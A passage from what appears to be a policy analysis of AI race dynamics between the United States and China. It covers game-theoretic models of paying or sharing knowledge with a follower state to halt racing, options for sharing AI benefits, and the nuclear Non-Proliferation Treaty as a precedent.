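Paying the follower to stop has drawbacks, although it looks simpler than sharing technology with it. A single large payment fails because the follower can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments avoid that problem, but the leader keeps advancing after the follower has stopped, so the gap between them grows.

Suppose a follower would give up for good once it was ten discoveries behind. At that point the leader can stop paying without risking a race. The follower expects this, so when it is nine behind it does better to start racing while it still has some chance. The leader expects that in turn, and stops paying when the follower is eight behind. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step back to the start, so neither side signs. Sharing knowledge prevents this because each transfer keeps the follower close enough to resume the race.

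Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge sustains a deal that cash payments would not when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. If discoveries are slow, the follower can expect cash payments for long enough that it stays in the deal.

In some cases of the model, only cash works. In the low-stakes example with y = 1 and b = 0.9, the leader will not share any discoveries, whatever the gap between the two states. But a payment of 3 per period until the breakthrough, three times the cost of research, keeps both states in the deal at any gap. This follower values research so highly that it would never give up without a deal, so the leader always gains two things by paying: fewer accidents and sole use of its own discoveries.

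Cash is weakest when the follower would eventually drop out anyway, and stronger when it would carry on for the everyday benefits. A widening gap also makes it less likely that an unexpected event will draw the follower back into the race. This reassures the leader but leaves the follower dependent on the leader's goodwill.

Stafford and Trager mention hosted access as another way to compensate the follower. It is closer to cash than to knowledge, because a follower that uses the technology without learning how it works falls further behind.

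### When one side cannot see the other

Both states can watch each other in the basic model. Stafford and Trager relax this in two extensions.

In one model, the follower can do research in secret. If the research succeeds, the follower may reach the breakthrough first, and if it fails, the follower still receives the leader's knowledge. But it can't profit from secret discoveries until it reveals them, and an accident would expose the research. When the follower would gain by cheating, the leader refuses to share in the first place. If the breakthrough is far away, or accidents are likely or very damaging, the follower keeps the deal even without inspections. For some parameter values, it keeps the deal even if an accident could never expose cheating, because it gets the leader's knowledge free and would have to pay for its own research.

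In the other extension, the follower can't see whether the leader has made a discovery. The leader therefore shares one discovery every few periods, whether or not it has made a new one. This can work if discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable, and if each is unlikely to be the breakthrough. But a leader that has the bad luck to go a long time without a discovery may have nothing left to share. The follower can't tell this from cheating, so the deal collapses.

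A real agreement would also have to define what counts as a discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose named milestones on a timetable. A date is easier to write into a treaty, but the follower still has to trust that the leader has handed over everything.

Neither extension covers the case where both sides are blind at once, though that case is closer to the position of two rival governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a useful way to compare drafts in that situation: the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first side to cheat the smallest increase in its chance of winning. In the example with a gap of two, a follower that breaks the deal openly raises its chance from zero to 24%. Secret research that went unnoticed for a year would raise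 it further.

### What a frustrated follower might do

If a deal fails, the gap also affects how recklessly each side behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state with more knowledge can choose an older version that it knows how to use safely, while a state with less knowledge has to take a bigger risk for the same performance.

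A follower that is far behind tends to wait if its technology is weak, but it gambles if it badly wants to avoid losing and its existing technology has a decent chance of winning. Letting a follower catch up when it would otherwise gamble reduces the overall risk of disaster, because it can then compete more safely. But if the two sides are less hostile, or the follower's technology is poor, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

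Knowledge transfers might calm a hostile rival that is nearly able to build frontier AI, but they could turn a state that had no real chance of building it into a dangerous competitor.

Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, a follower holds back its most powerful version if deploying it carries a disaster risk just above 17%. If safety research lowers that risk to just below 17%, the follower deploys it, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Stafford and colleagues find that further safety improvements reduce the danger once both sides are deploying their most powerful versions.

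### Applying the model to the United States and China

A negotiator would first need to know how far behind China is, and the answer depends on the measure. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, 93 days behind the best proprietary models. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, cites an index on which the same model scores 47 and the American leader 65. Kimi had ranked fourth in the world on the index's previous version and fell to twelfth when the tests became harder. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put the difference at about 3%, the lowest on record. These comparisons don't show how far ahead the companies' unreleased models are.

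The model measures the gap in discoveries rather than days, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. If 93 days equaled two discoveries, a period in the example would last about 19 days. At a 5% discount per period, a benefit a year away would then be worth only 37% of the same benefit today, a far steeper discount than most governments would apply. Negotiators would do better to ask how likely each side thinks China is to win an open race. American officials who believe their lead is growing have less reason to share anything.

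The everyday gains from AI are probably large enough that Chinese developers would keep building it even if they knew they couldn't win the race. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese developers strong enough to affect the industry's economics, compared with three American frontier companies. A longer American lead alone would therefore not end the race. By the model's logic, it would also make Washington less willing to share knowledge, so regular payments might last longer than technology transfers.

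China would also have to be able to resume racing if the United States cheated. The model assumes that a follower can do no research for years and then restart at full strength. In practice, its engineers would find other work and its data centres would age. Stafford and Trager suggest that a deal could let the follower research related technologies, as long as it did not work on the breakthrough itself. That would keep its experts employed, but it would also make work on the breakthrough easier to hide.

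Part of China's current AI capability depends on the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what China builds with its own chips, staff and data from what it gets through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation of American models. They argue for estimating the gap that would exist if the United States slowed down. In a knowledge-sharing deal, China could base a threat to resume racing only on its homegrown capability, since the United States would try to cut off the rest.

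American export policy conflicts with a self-enforcing agreement. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That would make China keener to accept a deal, but it would also weaken China's threat to race, which gives the United States a reason to keep the deal. The follower's threat to race and its promise not to must both be credible. Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes a similar condition in nuclear bargaining, where a state may win concessions by threatening to build weapons, provided it also assures the other side that it will forswear them in return.

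Distillation and theft also lower the value of what the leader offers. A follower that can extract last year's methods without permission has little reason to give up its programme for them. The United States would have to protect its knowledge before it could offer that knowledge in exchange. Knowledge also moves from China to the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. China therefore also has something to withhold, which the model leaves out.

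The number of Chinese developers also makes the penalty for cheating a problem. In the model, a single breach restarts the race permanently. If one of dozens of companies broke the rules without Beijing's knowledge, this would end an agreement both governments wanted to keep. Suspending transfers until the breach stops would be safer, as long as the follower would lose more from the suspension than it could gain by cheating.

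The hardest assumption to meet may be that the follower stops entirely. The pacing outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model does not require this, because the follower races until it catches up while the leader waits. But the leader may not be willing to wait. In one of their examples, a leader with a small lead earns 0.345 per unit of its initial profit if it keeps racing, but 0.340 if it waits for a rival that then keeps racing.

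Drafters therefore have to choose between two agreements. Stafford and Trager's would preserve the American lead, but China would have to give up the race while American research continued at full speed. An agreement based on Fudenberg and Koh's model would slow frontier development, but the United States would have to let China catch up. The first would be easier for the United States to sign, while China would more readily sign the second. Only the second would directly delay more dangerous systems.

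## Choosing what to share: money, model access, compute or knowledge

Any agreement has to specify what the leader will share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options by stage of production: the resources that go into a model, access to the finished model, and the money it earns. Michel Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall*, which lists options for the US government, adds security assistance and "seats at the table" where leaders make decisions about AI.

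| What the leader shares | Can the leader withdraw it? | Does it help the recipient build a rival system? | Which motive to race does it weaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits or tax revenue | Future payments only | Indirectly, by freeing other money | Commercial |
| Shares in AI companies | Only by freezing or seizing them | Indirectly | Commercial |
| Hosted access | Yes, at once | Somewhat, through distillation | Commercial, in part |
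| Older or narrower models | Yes, if hosted | Little | Security, if the model is defensive |
| Model weights | No | Yes | Commercial, and security in part |
| Compute for running models | Yes for cloud services, no for chips | Indirectly, by freeing other chips | Commercial, in part |
| Compute for training models | Yes for cloud services, no for chips | Yes, directly | Little |
| Data and expertise | No | Yes, if the recipient has chips | Little |
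| A voice in decisions | Yes, unless a treaty guarantees it | Little | Security, if the voice includes a veto |

The third column depends heavily on the recipient. Dennis and colleagues point out that chips, data, skilled staff and training methods are of limited use without one another. China has engineers, data and many capable developers, so it could put extra chips straight into a frontier programme. A country without those resources might only use the same chips to run medical software.

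### Money and shares

Companies could pay out part of their profits, as under the Windfall Clause, or governments could tax AI profits and spend the revenue on foreign aid. Aid needs no new institution, but it depends on each year's budget. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income, according to Dennis and colleagues, so recipients have good reason to doubt a promise of aid. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks. A fund that already holds the money would reassure recipients more than a pledge to raise it later.

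A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. It can buy the shares before anyone knows who will win, so recipients don't have to rely on the winner's promise to pay. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* similarly argues that, within a country, it is politically easier to spread ownership among citizens early than to redistribute wealth after it has accumulated.

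Suppose two rivals each own 30% of the other, and the winner ends up worth 100 and the loser nothing. The winner keeps 70 and the loser gets 30, the same result as if the winner had paid the loser 30. But a government can freeze shares that foreigners hold in its companies. Also, a country that isn't racing but owns part of an AI company would lose money if a slowdown reduced the company's value, so it might oppose the restraint that the agreement was meant to secure.

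### Access to models

Hosted access is the easiest of these benefits to deliver because companies already sell it. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main services in China, so offering access there would have been a real concession. In poorer countries the main obstacle was price. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a year of ChatGPT Plus cost at least 20% of the average annual income in low-income countries. Governments could subsidise access, or companies could charge less in those countries, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

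A follower would probably lose hosted access in a crisis, when it needed the model most. Hosted access can therefore give a follower the everyday gains from AI without much reducing its fear of military defeat.

Besides offering older or slower models, the leader could filter a hosted model's answers or limit how many copies run at once, as *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests. These controls protect the leader but don't reassure a follower worried about being cut off. Narrow defensive models are more promising. A model that only detects disease outbreaks, for example, would be fairly safe to hand over permanently, so the recipient would keep the protection if relations broke down. As a precedent for sharing protection with a rival, Dennis and colleagues cite the space surveillance data that the United States gives China to prevent satellite collisions.

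Cybersecurity is a harder case because finding a flaw helps both defenders and attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

A developer can share a model's weights by copying a file, but can never take them back. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint framework by Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, explains that recipients can remove a model's safeguards, and that the developer can't see how they use it or make them install a fix. The largest models also need substantial compute and expertise to run, so their weights are most useful to countries that are already strong in AI.

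*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers openly share more capable models only where they have shown that this is safe, and restrict access where there is a credible threat of misuse. That could keep model weights away from terrorists, but a model that passes a misuse test can still help a rival state build a more capable one.

### Compute, data and expertise

Sharing cloud access gives the leader more control than shipping chips, since the provider can increase, reduce or end access at any time. It is easier to limit a recipient to running existing models on cloud services that offer only ready-made tools than on those that let customers control the hardware almost directly. Dennis and colleagues suggest that providers could also classify customers' computing jobs to check that nobody is using shared compute to train a high-risk model.

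Compute shared for running models can still help a rival train new ones. A recipient could move its everyday services onto the shared machines and use its own chips for training. It could also run a strong model to produce synthetic data, which developers use to train later models.

Sharing compute for training is riskier, though it may slow frontier progress by moving chips away from leading developers. Dennis and colleagues count this as a drawback, but it is the aim of an agreement meant to slow the race, as long as the recipient doesn't use the chips for frontier work. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 40. If the leader moves 20 units to a joint pool for medical research, its frontier work slows and the follower's is unaffected. If the 20 units instead go to the follower for frontier training, the gap in compute falls from 60 units to 20.

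Data and expertise can't be taken back once shared. Sharing them could mean publishing datasets, explaining training methods or paying for university courses. Courses may benefit the leader, because graduates go where the jobs are. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2022 only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. Frontier training methods are worth far more than courses to a rival that already has engineers and data centres. Sharing these methods doesn't reduce what the winner of the race gains, but in Stafford and Trager's model a steady supply of knowledge can keep a follower from racing.

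### A voice in decisions

The options in *Sharing the AI Windfall* range from conference invitations and regular updates on American progress to a say in whether and how the United States deploys its most advanced systems. Other countries could also add their own tests to the ones American models must pass. For poorer countries, even a modest role would be new. According to a UN count cited by Dennis and colleagues, 118 countries took part in none of seven international AI governance initiatives, and only the G7 members took part in all seven. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) calls for a funded seat for developing countries, which would help those that cannot afford to send experts.

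An advisory seat would do little to reassure a military rival. A veto over the deployment of dangerous systems, which counts as power-sharing under the definitions used here, might reassure it, but the follower could use the veto to delay the leader while catching up.

The leader could instead limit what it builds. One option Justen lists is a verifiable commitment to make AI systems that refuse certain commands that could threaten other states. A follower that believed this commitment would have less to fear from losing, and it would gain no technology that helped it race. But the leader would struggle to prove that it has no second model without the restriction.

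### The same model, hosted or handed over

Benefits that the leader can't withdraw give the follower a stronger guarantee than those it can, but they are also riskier to share because they may make a rival more capable.

In an invented example, the United States offers China one model for a year in exchange for a promise not to race. Using the model is worth 10 a month more to China than using the best free model, until free models catch up after 12 months. If the United States hosts the model, it pays the running costs. If it hands over the weights, China pays 3 a month to run the model itself. Breaking its promise and racing again would be worth 50 to China at any time.

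| | Hosted access | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| China's gain from the model over the year if both sides keep the deal | 120 | 84 |
| China's gain if the United States ends the deal after three months | 30 | 84 |
| What China loses if it breaks the deal after three months | 90 | 0 |

With hosted access, China still keeps its promise after three months, because it would lose 90 and gain only 50 by breaking it. If it had the weights, it would lose nothing by racing again, and it would be better prepared to race because it could study the model's design and train its own systems on unlimited answers from the model.

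Hosted access becomes a weaker incentive to stay in the deal as free models improve. After seven months, the remaining access is worth only 50, so the United States would have to add a newer model by then to keep China in.

Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance each month, after the first, that the United States will cut it off. Hosted access is then worth about 72 to China, less than the 84 it would get from the weights. The two are worth the same when the monthly risk is about 7%, so a moderately distrustful recipient could still prefer hosting because the host pays for the compute. This calculation covers only everyday use. If China's defences relied on the model, being cut off during a conflict could do far more harm than losing a few months of benefits.

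T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper written for the G7, describes present access to AI as "fragile and reversible". It recommends binding access rights, continuity clauses and shared or jointly governed infrastructure. A continuity clause could require six months' notice before a cut-off. If the United States gave notice after three months, China would have nine months of access, worth 90, instead of three months, worth 30.

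But if China also got six months' notice after breaking its own promise, it would lose only 30 by cheating, less than the 50 it would gain. The clause should therefore protect the follower only while it keeps the deal. Someone other than the leader would have to decide whether the follower had broken the deal, or the leader could invent a breach whenever it wanted to leave. Joint infrastructure raises the same problem, because if the leader can't switch off a shared data centre alone, it needs someone else's agreement to cut off a follower that cheats.

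The leader could also combine the two forms by hosting its newest model and giving the follower the weights of older ones on a schedule. If the deal ended, the follower would keep the weights it had already received but lose access to the hosted model and any future weights. This works only if the older weights are still useful when the follower receives them.

### How much would spread anyway

Dennis and colleagues consider five objections, the first of which is that benefit-sharing may be redundant. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) similarly distinguishes deliberate sharing from the passive spread of resources through markets. The passive spread is fast. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

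The lag is probably longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* estimates it at four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

This leaves a narrow range of weights worth offering to China. On the index that Raschka uses, the Chinese open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Claude Fable 5, an American model about six months old in early December 2026. China would give up little for a model weaker than one it already has, while a much newer model could help it catch up. An older model that its developer never released might still be valuable, since companies may have reached these scores in private before their public models did.

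Access to a given model also loses value as prices fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The fall is fastest just after a model first reaches that score, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. At the average rate, performance that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 next year. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what users pay, but drafters should still avoid promising access to a named model. They could instead promise access to whatever model the leader was selling a set number of months earlier, or a fixed budget, which would buy more each year.

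This rapid spread hasn't ended the race. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". The reward for leading comes from capabilities that haven't spread yet. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models lagged the best closed ones by only about three months on average, yet in July 2026 employees of frontier companies described intense pressure to keep going. The race might have been even faster without open models, but sharing older ones seems unlikely to slow it much.

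Deliberate sharing can still matter to poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues answer the objection that sharing is redundant by arguing that heavy use of AI is expensive. At early-2025 prices, moderate use of a leading model cost about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices for models of the same quality have since fallen far enough to weaken this point. But cheaper models don't help people who cannot get online, and Dennis and colleagues note elsewhere that about a third of people worldwide lack reliable internet access.

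The supply of free models is also not certain to continue. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that the US government debated a ban and decided against it. A successful agreement with China could also reduce the supply, since some of the best free models come from the Chinese companies it would restrain. Countries that rely on those models would lose out, even though they were never in the race, so an agreement would have to offer them a replacement to win their support.

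### Four further objections

Benefit-sharing may also be too hard to achieve, because it requires several governments and companies to make sacrifices for others. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with measures that also benefit the giver, such as internet infrastructure and AI applications for health or farming. These could build trust, but they are a poor test of whether a government would make large transfers to a rival. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank authorised less than $8 million to help other countries buy American AI, even though such sales served American commercial interests.

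Another objection is that sharing increases risk by making misuse easier and bringing more competitors to the frontier. In response, Dennis and colleagues propose audits, restrictions on hosted models and checks on shared compute. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes such limits in its definition of benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology with training, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

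A workshop on the same framework produced more concrete proposals. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) suggests a shared public infrastructure with multilingual datasets, open-weight models and compute credits, perhaps starting at India's national supercomputers. It favours models that need few resources, which makes open weights easier to reconcile with non-proliferation, but the conflict returns if recipients ask for frontier models. The framework is therefore a better guide to what poorer countries should receive than to what would persuade China to slow down.

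Governments may also refuse to share AI for strategic reasons, and they are likely to be most reluctant when it matters most to their security. Dennis and colleagues suggest leaving out the capabilities most relevant to national security, but they concede that this would be hard to do and might leave little worth sharing. Leaving those capabilities out would also make sharing less effective at slowing the race, because they are the ones a rival most fears facing.

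Finally, the giver may use benefits to coerce recipients. A leading state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. It could also let a country become dependent on its models, then threaten to cut off access. Dennis and colleagues propose involving recipients in designing any scheme and holding givers to their commitments.

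Any agreement that offers benefits in exchange for restraint uses those benefits as leverage, so drafters need a way to tell a bargain from a threat. One test is whether the recipient could refuse the offer and be no worse off than before the leader began to apply pressure. By that test, new money or a new defensive model is a real offer. The US government would also consider an end to chip export controls a real offer, because it sees the controls as a security measure, but the Chinese government can reasonably say that it is being asked to make concessions to have a penalty removed.

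## Trading technology for restraint: the nuclear precedent

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the closest precedent for an agreement that trades technology for restraint. It promised help with civil nuclear energy to states that renounced nuclear weapons, and it inspired Stafford and Trager's model. Almost every state has joined, but scholars disagree about how much the offer of technology influenced their decisions.

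### From secrecy to a treaty

The United States first tried to keep its nuclear technology secret. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 effectively banned the release of sensitive nuclear data, even for industrial uses, according to the Arms Control Association. But the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Siracusa's *Eight Pillars of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime* explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was initially needed to monitor the programme.

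Countries that received this early help promised to use it peacefully, but they didn't have to give up nuclear weapons altogether. India received a research reactor from Canada and heavy water for it from the United States, and later used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion.

China's nuclear test in 1964 made the two superpowers keener on a general ban on the spread of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller, 2015) argues that the test frightened American officials because it showed that a poor country could build the bomb, and each new nuclear state might prompt others to follow. Until then, the United States had been willing to share nuclear weapons with some allies. By the end of 1966, the superpowers had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states that didn't already have it.

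Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. *The IAEA Solution* notes that the objectors included several countries that US intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade. They insisted on guaranteed access to civil technology, and from the second half of 1967 the superpowers revised their draft to include it. The UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968. Four of its articles contain the main bargain:

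- **Article II:** states without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them.
- **Article III:** these states let the IAEA inspect all their civil nuclear material, in a way that doesn't hamper their economic or technological development. Exporters may supply nuclear material to them only if the IAEA can inspect it.
- **Article IV:** every party has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".
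- **Article VI:** all parties promise to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

The followers' promises are much more specific than the leaders'. Inspectors can check whether a state has diverted plutonium, but Article IV of the NPT sets no amount, price or deadline for sharing technology. Some governments proposed specific duties to share information and materials, but the negotiators rejected those proposals, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*.

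The parties have argued over the vague wording ever since. Gregory, writing about Egypt's nuclear energy programme, reports that Egyptian officials described suppliers' export restrictions as a discriminatory breach of Article IV, and that the country's foreign minister raised them at the treaty's 1985 review conference. According to Hiroshima for Peace, non-aligned states still argue that suppliers should not restrict exports to members that have accepted full inspections. An AI agreement that promised followers "access" without specifying an amount and a date would probably lead to the same dispute.

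### The case that technology bought nothing

The political scientist Dane Swango rejects the idea that the treaty traded technology for restraint. *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) sets out his argument that the United States was already sharing civil nuclear technology before the treaty and afterwards still decided whom to help according to its wider interests. Article IV therefore required it to give up little. The treaty also did not reserve this help for members. Under Article III, a state that had refused to join and renounce nuclear weapons could still buy nuclear technology, including reactors, as long as the IAEA inspected what it bought.

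Swango also argues that the offer was aimed at the wrong countries. It was worth most to states with no nuclear industry, which were the least likely to build a bomb. In Swango's view, the superpowers mainly wanted to restrain West Germany and India, which both already had substantial nuclear programmes. West Germany also had reason to worry that a duty to share would help its commercial competitors. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty, since general access to American models is worth more to a country with no AI industry than to China.

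Stafford and Trager reply that, whatever Washington intended, it could not have persuaded the other states to accept the treaty without promising them technology. Swango's own account partly supports this, since non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not join a discriminatory system unless they received something in exchange. Their statements are good evidence that the promise helped secure agreement on the text, but weaker evidence about why any particular state chose to forgo nuclear weapons, because a government that had already decided against them would still have asked for whatever it could get.

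American policy just after the treaty also fits Swango's account. In February 1969, President Nixon ordered officials not to press other countries to sign or ratify it. If the government had thought it had secured their restraint by offering technology, it would presumably have pressed them to join.

### How suppliers made the offer conditional

India's nuclear test in May 1974 changed this policy. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses diplomatic records to show how the United States and Canada then made states that had not ratified the treaty fear for their nuclear supplies. American officials focused on Italy and Japan, which had signed but not ratified the treaty and seemed close to a decision.

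Italy wanted more nuclear power after the 1973 oil embargo, and it needed foreign uranium and credit to get it. American officials hinted that both would be harder to obtain outside the NPT. Canada was blunter when Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975. It promised only to consider Italy's uranium request seriously once Italy had ratified the treaty. Italy tried to arrange the inspections its suppliers required without joining, but its European partners and the United States refused. It ratified on 2 May 1975. Prime Minister Aldo Moro told an Italian ambassador that the suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification of the NPT". American and Canadian records largely support his account, though he may have found it convenient to blame foreigners for a disputed decision.

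In Japan, supporters of ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty argued that the country might otherwise lose its American nuclear fuel. This argument became much harder to make when Washington offered reactors to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. Opponents in Tokyo cited the offers as proof that Japan didn't need the treaty. The United States then demanded inspections of all nuclear facilities in both countries, Israel backed away, and no deal with Egypt was signed before Japan ratified in June 1976. Washington also had to undo earlier diplomacy by Henry Kissinger, who had secretly told Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify, because uncertainty about Japan's intentions would worry China.

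O'Mahoney also attributes South Korea's 1975 ratification to a Canadian threat to withhold reactors rather than to American pressure. The West German and Dutch parliaments needed no such pressure and had approved the treaty before India's test.

Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, finds that most major suppliers made their help conditional on non-proliferation agreements after 1974, and that this persuaded some states to join. But in 1980, more than 50 countries were still outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to GAO's *Evaluation Of U.S. Efforts To Promote Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an audit for the US Congress. Some of the most important of these countries objected that the treaty discriminated against them and could harm their civil programmes.

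Swango's argument therefore fits 1968 well and the years after 1974 less well. At first, the treaty promised technology only in general terms, and a state could get it without joining. Technology became an effective incentive only when suppliers refused to serve states outside the treaty. This was close to coercion, since Italy and Japan already depended on imported fuel and would have been worse off if they had refused to join. An AI agreement that reserved its benefits for members from the start would not have to rely on such threats later.

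Conditions also work only if all the main suppliers impose them. In 1975, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors and plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, though Brazil had not signed the treaty. Both enrichment and reprocessing can yield material for a bomb. That year, suppliers began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, and the meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But suppliers still compete. China, Russia and the United States are now vying to supply South-East Asia, where Indonesia and Vietnam want their own enrichment and reprocessing programmes, according to oiip's *Atoms for ASEAN* (2026). In AI, the United States could hardly make access to its models conditional on restraint while Chinese companies give away models that are only months behind.

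### Did the help spread the bomb?

Some of the technology offered as a reward for restraint also makes it easier to build a weapon. The strongest statistical evidence comes from *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), which covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. The study estimates how likely a country without nuclear weapons was to acquire them in any given year, and whether "sensitive" help from another state changed that likelihood. Help counted as sensitive if it involved weapon design, large amounts of bomb-grade material, or plants that could make such material. The estimates control for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade.

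Sensitive help raised the yearly risk by 711%, or about eightfold. When Kroenig compared recipients with similar countries that received none, the increase was more than 1,200%. Countries that want a bomb are more likely to seek help, which could explain part of this result. But among the 18 countries with active weapons programmes, sensitive help still raised the risk by 338%.

The percentages are much less certain than they look because the sample contains few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in this period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive help. Nine other countries received it, and of these only North Korea has since built a bomb. Japan, for example, received French help with reprocessing from 1971 and never built one. Still, dropping China, Israel or Pakistan from the data did not change the main finding.

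Kroenig also excludes ordinary power reactors, research reactors, fuel services and scientific exchanges, which make up most of what Article IV promises. Two other studies, both cited by Stafford and Trager, come closer to testing the treaty's bargain. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries with civil nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern for technical help from the IAEA. Training and equipment for a civil programme can give a country people and facilities that it could use for a military one. But Fuhrmann also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

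A negotiator needs to know whether civil help raises the risk of a weapons programme more than membership lowers it. Suppose a country has a 10% chance of starting a programme. If civil help doubles this to 20% and membership then halves it, the bargain has left the risk unchanged. But if the country would have received the same help from someone else, its chance would have been 20% without the bargain, so persuading it to join has halved the risk. Offering technology in return for restraint is therefore a much better deal when the technology would have spread anyway.

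Neither effect is easy to isolate. States that never wanted a bomb had little to lose by joining the treaty, so membership may partly reflect existing peaceful intentions. The members' record is hard to interpret for the same reason. National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) notes that US intelligence had warned of as many as 15 countries with reasons to develop nuclear weapons, but only five more did so after 1968. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa gave up its weapons before joining. Only North Korea joined before developing weapons, but the others may have stayed out because they wanted the bomb.

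Security guarantees make it harder still to tell whether access to civil nuclear technology persuaded countries not to build weapons. Italy, Japan, West Germany and South Korea were all allies of the United States, which promised to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In Kroenig's main model, a defence pact with a nuclear state is associated with a proliferation risk about 83% lower, though the estimate is imprecise and the effect is not clear among states with active weapons programmes. An analysis of more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, finds that suppliers mainly wanted to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and enemies of their enemies. Some allies that received reactors may therefore have forgone weapons because they already felt protected.

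A security guarantee is much easier to give to an ally than to a rival. The United States could promise to protect Japan against hostile AI systems, and Japan might then see less need for its own frontier programme, but China would not believe the same promise. Gavin and colleagues observe that extending nuclear protection to allies also required the protector to have more nuclear forces. A similar promise in AI could give the leading country another reason to keep racing.

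### North Korea, India and Iran

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and showed how a member could leave with much of what it needed for a bomb. After a dispute over how much plutonium it had made, it agreed in 1994 to freeze production. In exchange, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors and deliver 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The reactors fell years behind schedule. Meanwhile, Pakistan was helping North Korea with uranium enrichment, starting in 1997 according to Kroenig. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

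Both sides could still back out of the deal, because North Korea had frozen its plutonium plants without dismantling them, and the most valuable benefit, the reactors, was always some years away. In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower's ability to resume racing gives the leader a reason to keep its promises, but here it also made the deal easier to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It doesn't require the state to return the technology it received as a member.

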